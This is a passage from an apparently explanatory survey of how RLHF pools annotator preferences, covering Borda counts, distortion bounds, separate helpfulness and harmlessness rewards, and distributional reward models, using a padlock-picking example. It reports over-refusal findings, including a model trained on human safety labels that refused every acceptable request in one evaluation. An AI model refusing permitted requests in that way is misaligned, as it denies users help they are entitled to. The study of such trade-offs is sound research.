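A Borda count depends on which replies annotators compare. Suppose choices are firm again and annotators also compare a fourth reply, a vague warning about tampering with locks, with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a harmlessness of 0.9. The majority values it at 0.18 and the minority at 0.82. All annotators prefer the partial answer to it, but only 60% prefer the full answer to it. The partial answer's average win rate rises from 0.50 to 0.67 while the full answer's stays at 0.60, so the partial answer comes first.

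The vague warning makes a difference because it falls inside the wide gap that the minority sees between the partial and the full answer, but outside the narrow gap that the majority sees. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that a reply's Borda count is the average, across people, of the share of sampled replies that each person ranks below it. If everyone's utilities were spread evenly over the same range, that share would track utility exactly, and pooling would rank replies by their average utility. If utilities bunch in the middle, as in a bell curve, pooling gives too little weight to very strong likes and dislikes.

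That is bad for the student who needs the Pell Grant. It may be good elsewhere, since Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the general tendency as a preference for broadly acceptable replies over polarising ones, and report the classic complaint that this favours the bland. The tendency isn't reliable, because the polarising reply wins in the padlock example with three replies and firm choices.

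Near-duplicate replies can also change which answer ranks first. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the pool contains four wordings of the partial answer, alongside the full answer, the refusal and the vague warning. Annotators split evenly between any two wordings, so each wording wins half of its comparisons with the other three. This lowers each wording's average win rate from 0.67 to 0.58. The full answer stays at 0.60 and returns to first place, although no annotator's preferences have changed.

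Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives replies in a crowded region less weight in the fit, so that adding another paraphrase makes little difference. The developer has to decide when two replies count as close. Annotators who weight harmlessness differently might disagree about whether a reply with one extra warning is a paraphrase of the original.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

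Putting the wrong reply first matters little if the two are almost equally good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means users may get half of what they could have had. For the padlock population alone, the ratio is 0.84/0.58 = 1.45 with firm choices and 1 with β = 5.

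Their model makes several assumptions. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each annotator is a random draw from the population who chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry rule with the same β. Labels are unlimited. Where training must keep the chat model near its starting point, Gölz and colleagues hold the best achievable model to the same limit. (Zero has to mean "worthless" for the ratio to make sense, because adding 1 to all utilities would shrink it without changing anyone's preferences.)

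Some loss is unavoidable for any method. Suppose a fifth of users value reply A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other four fifths value A at 0 and every alternative at 0.1. With β = 5, labels between A and any alternative split almost exactly 50/50, because the minority's strong preference for A balances the majority's weak preference against it. Labels between two alternatives also split evenly. The data therefore don't distinguish A from the alternatives, although A's average utility is 0.20 and that of each alternative is 0.08. A method can only guess, and with many alternatives it will nearly always choose one of them, which gives 40% of A's average utility.

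Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible replies and each annotator gives one comparison. The value is 2.53 at β = 5 and approaches β/2 for large β. If each annotator gives several comparisons, a clever method might find patterns within one person's labels and escape the bound. RLHF does not look for such patterns, and the bound still applies to it.

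Without a limit on how far the chat model can move, RLHF always ends up giving the reply with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most the square of the expression above (6.4 at β = 5), and at least roughly β when β is large. The upper bound contains a square because the proof bounds the logistic curve between straight lines twice, and each use multiplies the bound by 2.53 at β = 5. The proof for Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chat model to do well against any rival in direct comparisons instead of scoring replies, uses the lines only once, and the resulting guarantee matches the lower bound exactly.

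| Method | Distortion with no limit on movement | Distortion when the model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β for large β; at most 6.4 at β = 5 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | 2.53 at β = 5, about β/2 for large β | The same |
| Any method, one comparison per annotator | At least 2.53 at β = 5, about β/2 for large β | The same |

The exponential entry is the most serious objection to pooling, and an example with three replies and β = 5 shows where it comes from. Suppose 97% of users value reply C at 1, reply A at 0.2 and reply B at 0, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The starting model almost never writes C, and the limit on how far training can move the model keeps it that way, so in practice the choice is between A and B. Reply A is much better, with an average utility of 0.19 against 0.03 for B.

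Now suppose C appears in the labelled data about 150 times as often as A or B, perhaps because the replies came from a different model. Nearly every comparison involving A or B is then with C. A wins 3.2% of its comparisons with C, while B wins 3.6% because its few supporters pick it almost every time. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and RLHF moves nearly all the probability from A to B. Direct comparisons of A and B favour A by 71 to 29, but they are too rare to affect the fit.

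Users end up with less than a sixth of the average utility they could have had. At β = 10, if the majority values A at 0.1 instead of 0.2 and C is about 22,000 times as common as the others, a minority of 0.02% is enough to produce the same mistake, and the loss is 500-fold. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so it has the same problem. Gölz and colleagues also prove that no function of β limits the loss if a sampling procedure may choose the two replies in a pair jointly rather than independently.

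### The 2026 reply

The example depends on a large mismatch between the replies annotators compared and the replies the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues took up that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

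Their version of RLHF includes reward clipping, which confines the scores to a fixed range before the chat model trains on them. For penalty strengths in a range they consider representative, the distortion grows in proportion to βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's frequency in the labelled data and its frequency in the starting model's output. Raising that ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles its logarithm, from 4.6 to 9.2, so the guarantee gets worse slowly as the mismatch grows. If annotators compare replies sampled from the starting model, the distortion is at most proportional to β, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

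This is the best theoretical support for pooling. It removes the exponential loss without identifying the annotators or adding a second reward model. But at β = 5 even an optimal method may deliver only 40% of the achievable average, and RLHF matches the optimum only up to a constant. The bound therefore doesn't establish for every population that RLHF in the matched case is "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model", as a lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes it. The result does establish that switching to another method that uses the same anonymous comparisons would not improve the worst case by much.

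Neither paper measures how often bad cases occur. Their populations are hypothetical, and pooling loses nothing on the padlock population at β = 5, even though its two groups are sharply opposed. Pooling could therefore do well on most prompts despite the dispute over worst cases, provided that real labelling resembles the model in the respects that matter.

### How close real labelling comes

Developers can meet the sampling condition. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked replies from the company's own models, which is close to the matched case. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' replies is in the mismatched case, and one who keeps old labels gradually moves into it as the chat model changes.

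Gölz and colleagues are more worried about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between replies from two anonymous models. It fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all the votes, much as a developer would fit a pooled reward, but it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. According to their results, when the pairs depend on each other in this way, the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

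The assumption about noise is harder to check. Annotators do contradict themselves, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with each other less often on hard pairs than on easy ones, which is what noise concentrated in near-ties would produce. But pooling also requires that hesitation reflect how little an annotator cares, and that it do so in the same way for everyone. If the cautious minority in the padlock example also happened to label carelessly, its votes would split more evenly and a strong objection would look like a mild one.

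Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, doubt that a label always reflects a stable value. They cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion or made up a preference on the spot, and say this is common for the value judgments that matter most in training. Where they are right, a win rate close to one half may reflect annotators who have no view rather than a weak one.

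In a real reward model, the scores of different replies also can't be set independently, because a single network produces all of them and changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the reply, fitting it to the labels can rank one reply below another that every annotator likes less. This could not happen if each score could be set independently, because a reply that everyone prefers always has the higher Borda count. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

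The gap between annotators and users is probably the widest. In the model of Gölz and colleagues, each annotator is drawn independently from the user population. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, so pooling them can at best serve the average contractor. That would make little difference in the padlock example with β = 5, where the partial answer comes first for almost any mix of the two groups, but it would matter a great deal for a question like the one about the Pell Grant, because a small group of contractors might include nobody who had ever needed one.

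Some of the missing information would be easy to collect. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the types of annotator in a population and their proportions, provided that the developer records which labels came from the same person. The time an annotator takes to decide may also indicate how strong the preference is. Most annotators already label many pairs on a computer, so a developer who pools their labels anonymously often discards this information without saving the cost of gathering it.

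## The case for scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately

Developers can ask annotators to judge separately which of two replies is more helpful and which is more harmless. They then train one reward model on each set of answers and combine the two scores with a formula they choose. Supporters say annotators should report what the replies are like, while the developer should decide openly how much helpfulness to give up to avoid harm. They also expect each model to learn its own task better. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that small reward models trained on both kinds of label often judged less accurately than models trained on one.

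The padlock annotators agree when asked about each quality separately and disagree only when asked one overall question. If a developer then combines the separate scores as a weighted sum, the partial answer ranks first for any weight w on helpfulness between 0.11 and 0.82. That range includes the annotators' average of 0.58 and nearly any compromise weight a developer might choose.

The exact weight therefore matters less than having two scores, if the model can write a reply that does well on both. If it could only answer in full or refuse, the choice would flip at w = 0.50 and the original dispute would return.

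### Why an order is not enough

The wide range depends on knowing that the partial answer is almost as harmless as the refusal, and pairwise labels may not show this. If annotators always label a given pair the same way, their labels give only the order of the replies: full, partial, refusal for helpfulness, and the reverse for harmlessness. With equally many labels on each pair and a limit on the size of the scores, a reward model would place the partial answer halfway between the other two on both scales. The weighted sum would then never rank it first outright, because all three replies would tie at w = 0.5 and either the full answer or the refusal would win at any other weight.

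If annotators hesitate over small differences, as they did with β = 5 in the case for pooling, the gaps between fitted scores are exactly five times those in the original table, which restores the range of 0.11 to 0.82. Developers can also collect the missing information directly by asking annotators about each reply on its own.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately, using labels from 70 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and could mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or financial crime. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks to score unsafe replies above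 zero and safe ones below. If annotators marked the partial answer as safe, it would fall on the same side of zero as the refusal.

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, extended the scheme to 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

### Sums, switches and limits

The weighted sum can also be written as

helpfulness − λ × harm,

where harm is 1 − harmlessness and λ = (1 − w)/w. This gives the same ranking, and the partial answer comes first when λ is between 0.22 and 8.

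Meta used a switch instead. For *Llama 2* (2023), the company trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, although it deliberately included some data of each kind in both. The rule for combining them was:

- use the safety score if the prompt is flagged as risky or the reply's safety score is below a threshold;
- otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the padlock prompt isn't flagged. The full answer is scored on safety and gets 0, while the partial answer and the refusal are scored on helpfulness and get 0.8 and 0. If the prompt is flagged, all three are scored on safety, and the refusal beats the partial answer by 1.0 to 0.9. Much of the trade-off therefore depends on which prompts the developer flags.

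In Safe RLHF, the developer sets a limit on harm and lets training find the weight. The aim is to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average cost at or below the limit. Training maximises helpfulness − λ × cost and adjusts λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, as it goes:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit),

where α sets the speed of adjustment. If λ = 1, α = 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to 1.08. It keeps rising while the model is too harmful, then falls once the average cost drops below the limit, so training doesn't keep buying extra safety with helpfulness. Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two, which demanded an average well on the safe side.

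Over three rounds, the share of harmful replies to the researchers' evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by crowdworkers. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. But the starting model, Alpaca-7B, had little safety training, and the researchers added new adversarial prompts after the first round, so the improvement can't all come from separating the labels.

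Ji and colleagues provide a more informative comparison, having collected both separate and overall labels on the same pairs and trained three models each way. All three had higher win rates over the starting model on both helpfulness and harmlessness when trained with separate labels. For the model built on Llama 2, for example, the harmlessness win rate was 94.0% with separate labels and 88.6% with overall ones. However, they used Safe RLHF for the separate labels and ordinary RLHF for the overall ones, so the training method may explain some of the difference.

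Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness too heavily, and values of 5 and above favoured harmlessness too heavily. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the adjustable multiplier. The choice of λ can therefore matter more than the padlock example suggests, where 0.5 and 5 would both select the partial answer. Their scores use different scales from the padlock scores, and many real prompts may have no compromise as good as that partial answer. GPT-4 judged the comparison, and its instructions for scoring harmlessness also favoured more helpful information in replies that were already safe, so the two measures weren't fully separate.

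The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the training algorithm as well as the weight. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) tested weights from 0.2 to 0.8 on a dataset with separate labels. The competing methods that did best on harmlessness usually lost a lot of helpfulness, while the paper's own method kept much more of it with a slightly lower harmlessness score.

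A limit on average harm also permits some harmful replies. If a developer applied one to the padlock prompt alone and set it at 0.5, the most helpful policy would give the full answer about 44% of the time and the partial answer the rest, because 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.1 ≈ 0.5. In practice the average covers all the training prompts, so very safe replies to some can offset dangerous replies to others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and proposes a version designed to meet it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the chat model is writing and leaves its weights unchanged, which should make the balance easier to revise later.

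### Written rules and a product

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced most human safety labels with rules. The OpenAI team had found that when instructions were vague, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere.

Their method starts from a written policy that says which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse briefly, and which it should refuse with more care. A language model checks each reply against simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". The total reward is

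helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is mostly the estimated probability that a statement, or a combination of statements, is true of the reply. The researchers fit the weights so that the total ranks sample replies in the order the policy requires. They needed only 518 human-labelled replies, which they used to tune the checking prompts.

Members of the research team then compared three models without knowing which was which:

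| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Acceptable requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.64% | 98.13% |
| With human safety labels | 100.00% | 84.70% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% |

Mu and colleagues summarise each row with an F1 score, which is itself a choice to weight the two columns equally. The rule-based model scores 97.1 and the model trained on human safety labels scores 91.7. If we use a weighted average instead, the rule-based model comes first whenever the weight on answering acceptable requests is between 0.18 and 0.76. Someone who cares almost exclusively about safety would still prefer the model trained on human labels. The evaluation included only 70 prompts that called for a brief refusal, and the judges knew the policy well, so it mainly measures how closely each model follows OpenAI's rules.

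The human-labeled data also contained too few low-rated refusals of acceptable requests. As a result, the first model trained on it refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set. Nobody noticed the gap until training, and the researchers had to fix the data before making the comparison.

OpenAI's later method, which it used for GPT-5, multiplies the two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward for a safety-related prompt as

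reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the content policy has a safety score of 0, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for it, while a minor violation lowers the reward only partly. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

Applied to the padlock replies, most of these formulas select the partial answer:

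| Way of combining the scores | Full answer | Partial safe answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Helpfulness − λ × harm, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Switch, prompt not flagged | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Switch, prompt flagged | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Product | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to refuse or comply and one trained on the product of its helpfulness and safety scores. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the second model was safer where the user's intent was unclear and about as safe elsewhere. On malicious prompts, it scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the rubric, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and rewards safety advice.

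The human evaluation is less open to this objection, because reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgment. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time, and the other model's 30%. They also tended to prefer the new model's reply when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together. Evidently, people who weigh the two differently can often accept the same compromise, as both padlock groups nearly do.

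*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but makes refusals more constructive.

### Agreement on one quality at a time

If conflicting weights cause much of the disagreement, annotators should agree more when they judge one quality at a time. To test this, Dai and colleagues also had crowdworkers label replies from their first round with a single overall preference. *BeaverTails* (2023), a sibling project whose labelling method Safe RLHF followed, reports agreement for each quality too.

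| Dataset and question | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF: which reply is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Safe RLHF: which is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF: safety | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| BeaverTails: which is more helpful? | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails: which is more harmless? | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails: is this reply safe? | 81.68% | 0.63 |

The kappas are rough conversions that assume two equally common answers, so that chance agreement is 50%.

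In Safe RLHF, asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately raised agreement between annotators by five to seven percentage points. Agreement between crowdworkers and the researchers who checked their work also rose, from below 80% to at least 90%. The effect is modest, and annotators still disagree with each other on about a third of comparisons. As with the SHARD labels, error or differences in perception presumably explain much of the remaining disagreement.

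BeaverTails annotators agreed on each separate quality about as often as Safe RLHF annotators agreed on the overall question. InstructGPT's screened labellers, who made one overall judgment, agreed more often than either group, at 72.6%. The prompts, replies and annotators all differ, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the question, but they suggest that it matters less than the other conditions. Agreement rises most when annotators are asked whether a single reply is safe, perhaps because they otherwise have to rank two replies that are both harmless or both clearly harmful.

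The evidence from the PKU-SafeRLHF project is inconclusive. Ji and colleagues found that annotators remained inconsistent even after extensive training, so they showed them GPT-4's recommended labels and reasoning before the final judgments. Annotators who read the same recommendation may agree more even if they didn't reach the same view independently.

### When one judgment colours the other

Annotators may also find it hard to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that crowdworkers could struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", so they wrote guides with examples. In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The detailed answer counts as more helpful, because helpfulness here means doing what the user asked, and the refusal counts as more harmless.

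An example in PKU-SafeRLHF points the other way. A user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One reply explains how to do it through an intermediary, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The dataset labels the warning as both more harmless and more helpful. The annotator may have thought a lawyer would serve the user better, which is close to what Yuan and colleagues call indirect helpfulness, or disapproval of bribery may have affected both judgments, but the label doesn't show which.

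BeaverTails reports no significant correlation between a reply's helpfulness score and its safety label. This makes a strong overall bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. Harmful replies to harmful questions are often more complete, and annotators' disapproval could lower their helpfulness scores enough to cancel that advantage.

If annotators' judgments of harm affect their helpfulness ratings, a developer can end up with a different trade-off from the one stated. Suppose annotators lower their helpfulness ratings by k × harm. The combined reward becomes helpfulness − (λ + k) × harm, so a developer who sets λ = 1 is actually using a weight of 1 + k. The padlock ranking would stay the same for any k below 7, but closer rankings would change at a smaller k.

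### Disputes that move into the scores

Even with separate labels, the harmlessness model pools judgments from people who may disagree about what counts as harm or see different risks in the same reply. Suppose half the annotators rate the partial padlock answer's harmlessness at 0.9 and the others, like the storage worker described earlier, rate it at 0.1. If the fitted score is the average, 0.5, the range of weights for which the partial answer wins shrinks from 0.11–0.82 to 0.38–0.71. If everyone rates it at 0.1, the partial answer doesn't win at any weight.

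Written policies also differ. *CourtGuard* (2026) rechecked safety labels from PKU-SafeRLHF against another rubric, aligned with the categories of the industry group MLCommons. Most of the labels that changed were for borderline replies that stated facts neutrally but could still help someone cause harm. A label can therefore change under a new rubric even if no one misread the reply.

Critics add that someone must still choose the weight, and this is true of every formula here. Even a product implies a weighting, because halving safety lowers the reward as much as halving helpfulness. If a stricter policy gave the partial padlock answer a safety score of 0.5 instead of 0.9, its reward would fall from 0.72 to 0.40. A perfectly safe refusal that suggested a locksmith and scored 0.5 for helpfulness would then beat it. The trade-off now depends on how the policy defines safety rather than on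 a number in the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe a change of this kind in OpenAI's policy, which used to require refusing requests for advice on wrongdoing and now depends on whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm.

Supporters reply that a developer can publish these choices, just as it can publish written guidelines. Publishing them helps less when the scores are combined in a complicated way. *Pragma-VL* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, produces a score for each quality and a combined score whose balance depends on the request. The separate scores can still be inspected, but a network learns the balance, so no single published weight describes the trade-off. Separate scores also don't settle the dispute over who has the authority to make these choices.

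### Trade-offs that a sum cannot reach

A weighted sum can also fail to select some compromises at any weight. Suppose a general overview of how padlocks work scores 0.45 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the only alternatives are the full answer and the refusal. The overview's weighted value is always 0.45, but the better of the other two is always worth at least 0.50, so no choice of w will select the overview.

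Safe RLHF's limit on the average doesn't help select the overview, because a model that gives the full answer half of the time and refuses the other half averages 0.5 on both qualities, which is higher than the overview on each. Multiplying the two scores does select the overview, which gets 0.20, while the full answer and the refusal each get 0.

Whether the sum gives the wrong result depends on how harm accumulates. If only the total matters, alternating between a full answer and a refusal is slightly better than giving everyone the overview. If the developer considers any lock-picking guide unacceptable, or wants users with the same question to be treated similarly, it needs to score each reply individually with a different rule, such as multiplying the two scores or setting a firm cutoff. The problem doesn't arise in the original example because the partial answer's two scores add up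 to 1.7, and any total above 1 lets it win at some weight.

Another approach is to wait until the model is used to choose the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains a model to write replies that strike different balances, then generates several and picks the best for a given weight. The method achieved better combinations of the two scores than standard training, but only with this selection step, because standard training already optimises the weighted sum directly. Larger reward models supplied the final scores, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the replies.

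### How far the method extends to style

Rule-based rewards already cover some kinds of style. Mu and colleagues reward a short apology in a refusal, penalise judgmental language, and expect more empathy when a user mentions self-harm. A company can reasonably set such standards for everyone. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) goes a little further by treating humour as a third objective beside helpfulness and harmlessness.

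Without a separate score, style tends to be counted as part of helpfulness. Dai and colleagues' instructions for judging helpfulness, for example, include clarity, politeness and whether the reply engages the user. Scoring length or warmth separately would show the developer how much each contributes, but the developer would have to choose and test a weight for every quality added.

Length is harder to handle because some people give it a positive weight and others a negative one. Everyone in the padlock example would accept more harmlessness if the reply stayed equally helpful, so a reply that scores well on both comes close to satisfying both groups. But if half of users value the longer necklace answer 0.1 more than the shorter one, and the other half value it 0.1 less, the average weight on length is zero, and even a perfect length score would not help the developer choose between the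 two answers.

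## The case for a reward that records disagreement or varies by user

When half of users want a long answer about necklaces and half want a short one, a single score for length describes neither group's preference. Some researchers think training should preserve this kind of disagreement among annotators. A *distributional reward model* predicts a spread of scores for each reply, so a developer can see which replies divide people. A *personalised reward model* takes the user as an extra input, so it can score the same reply differently for different users.

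In the padlock example, the full answer has a mean value of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.39. The partial answer has a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.04. A single score could at best convey the means.

Ordinary reward models often score divisive replies almost as decisively as uncontroversial ones. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined 1–5 ratings from HelpSteer2. The average gap between its scores for two replies was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite replies.

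### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two kinds of distributional model. The mean-and-variance version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply, and treats each annotator's value as a random draw from that normal distribution. If an annotator preferred A to B, the training loss is

−ln Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A wider spread pulls the predicted probability towards one half. With a gap of 1 between the means, the model predicts that 92% of annotators prefer A if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2.

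The categorical version fixes a list of evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each. Its loss is

−ln [P(score of A > score of B) + ½ P(scores equal)],

which the model calculates by adding up the probabilities of all combinations of the two scores. This version can represent two camps, such as 60% of annotators at 0.90 and 40% at 0.10. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would peak at 0.58, a value that no padlock annotator holds.

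Neither spread measures uncertainty from a shortage of data, and both would remain with unlimited labels. To measure disagreement across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within replies).

For the three padlock replies, the means have a variance of 0.030 and the average variance within a reply is 0.103, so r² is 0.23. Differences between annotators account for the other 77% of the variation. In the researchers' own experiments, r² fell when they mixed helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels.

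### Learning from ties and strong preferences

The losses above use only the direction of each preference. Zhang and colleagues' model, Mean-Var (KL), also uses its strength. The model predicts a normal distribution for the difference between two replies' scores and divides it into ranges:

- a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie;
- from 0.5 to 1.5, one reply is slightly better;
- from 1.5 upwards, it is significantly better.

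Suppose two replies have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, split equally between the two replies. A single-score model would give a gap of zero in both cases. The model that predicts these proportions is trained to minimise the KL divergence, a measure of how far they are from the annotators' actual proportions.

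The model also accounts for annotators' tendency to like or dislike similar replies together. During training, the variance of the difference between the two replies' scores is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. In their version of the model, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that ρ is zero.

Zhang and colleagues identified divided pairs by looking for replies with wide spreads and similar means. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher "divided" score than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, they treated a small reward gap as the sign that a pair was divided. They tested the models on HelpSteer2 and on MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair.

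| Reward model | AUROC on MultiPref | AUROC on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-score models | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Mean and variance, trained on the direction of preference only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-Var (KL) | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier trained on individual 1–5 ratings | – | 0.648 |

Mean-Var (KL) predicted annotators' preferences as accurately as an ordinary reward model, so the extra output did not reduce accuracy. But it was poor at finding divided pairs. If the scores of divided pairs and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.615, a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs would catch only about 19% of the divided ones. Strongly divided pairs make up 11% of MultiPref, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

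The classifier may be more useful for choosing which prompts people should check by hand. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some models' replies complied and others refused, and in eight the request was ambiguous. They didn't report the same counts for lower-ranked prompts, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking helped.

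### Why comparisons leave the spread uncertain

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't show how large a standard deviation is in absolute terms.

A few comparisons may not even show which reply is divisive. If annotators in the padlock example always pick the reply they prefer, all three pairs split 60/40. A mean-and-variance model can match those splits almost exactly by giving the full answer a standard deviation of 1, the refusal 0.01 and the partial answer 0.001. It can match them equally well with the values for the full answer and the refusal swapped, although the true standard deviations of those two replies are identical. Comparisons with many other replies would narrow the possibilities,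 but most datasets contain few comparisons for each prompt.

Fang and colleagues add two *anchors*, which are yes-or-no labels on a single reply. One records whether the reply's value is above a low threshold and the other whether it is above a high one, which amounts to rating the reply bad, normal or good. Suppose the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.8, and that 84% of people put a reply above the first and 50% above the second. If the values are normally distributed, the mean is 0.8, because half of them lie above it. The standard deviation is 0.4, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean. If 98% had put the reply above the low threshold, the standard deviation would be 0.2.

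In their experiments, however, the anchors came from an existing reward model or an LLM judge instead of people. The predicted spread may therefore partly reflect inconsistency in how the judge scores similar replies. The anchors also include the judge's quality ratings, which could raise accuracy without improving the measure of disagreement. When Fang and colleagues trained small models on MultiPref, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 73.2% without anchors to between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. On another benchmark, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%, slightly higher than one anchored version at 58.2%. Neither benchmark shows whether anchors help a model identify pairs on which annotators disagree.

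### Shrinking the gap or avoiding the lower tail

If a developer expects people to disagree about two replies, training can put their rewards closer together. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, do this for datasets with one label per pair. They ask a language model for ten simulated judgments and calculate a margin m, which is 0 for a 5–5 split, 0.4 for 7–3 and 1 for 10–0. The loss becomes

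−ln logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

so training pushes replies further apart when the simulated judges agree. The researchers then asked three people to estimate how many in ten would prefer each reply, for 150 pairs. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80.

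The margin mainly makes up for missing labels, since pooling several people's labels on each pair also shrinks the gap for pairs they disagree on. The margin still can't distinguish an indifferent population from a polarised one.

A distributional model also lets training avoid replies that some people strongly dislike. Instead of the mean score, the developer can maximise a low quantile, such as the score that a reply exceeds for 99% of people, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Subtracting one standard deviation gives the full padlock answer a score of 0.19, the partial answer 0.80 and the refusal 0.03.

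The partial answer already has the highest mean, so here the penalty only widens its lead. The penalty would change the result if 95% of annotators put helpfulness first. The full answer would have the higher mean, 0.86 to 0.81, but subtracting one standard deviation from each would put the partial answer ahead, 0.80 to 0.69. Maximising the 1% quantile is stricter still. A minority of 2% that strongly disliked the full answer could block it, though a minority of 0.5% would have no effect.

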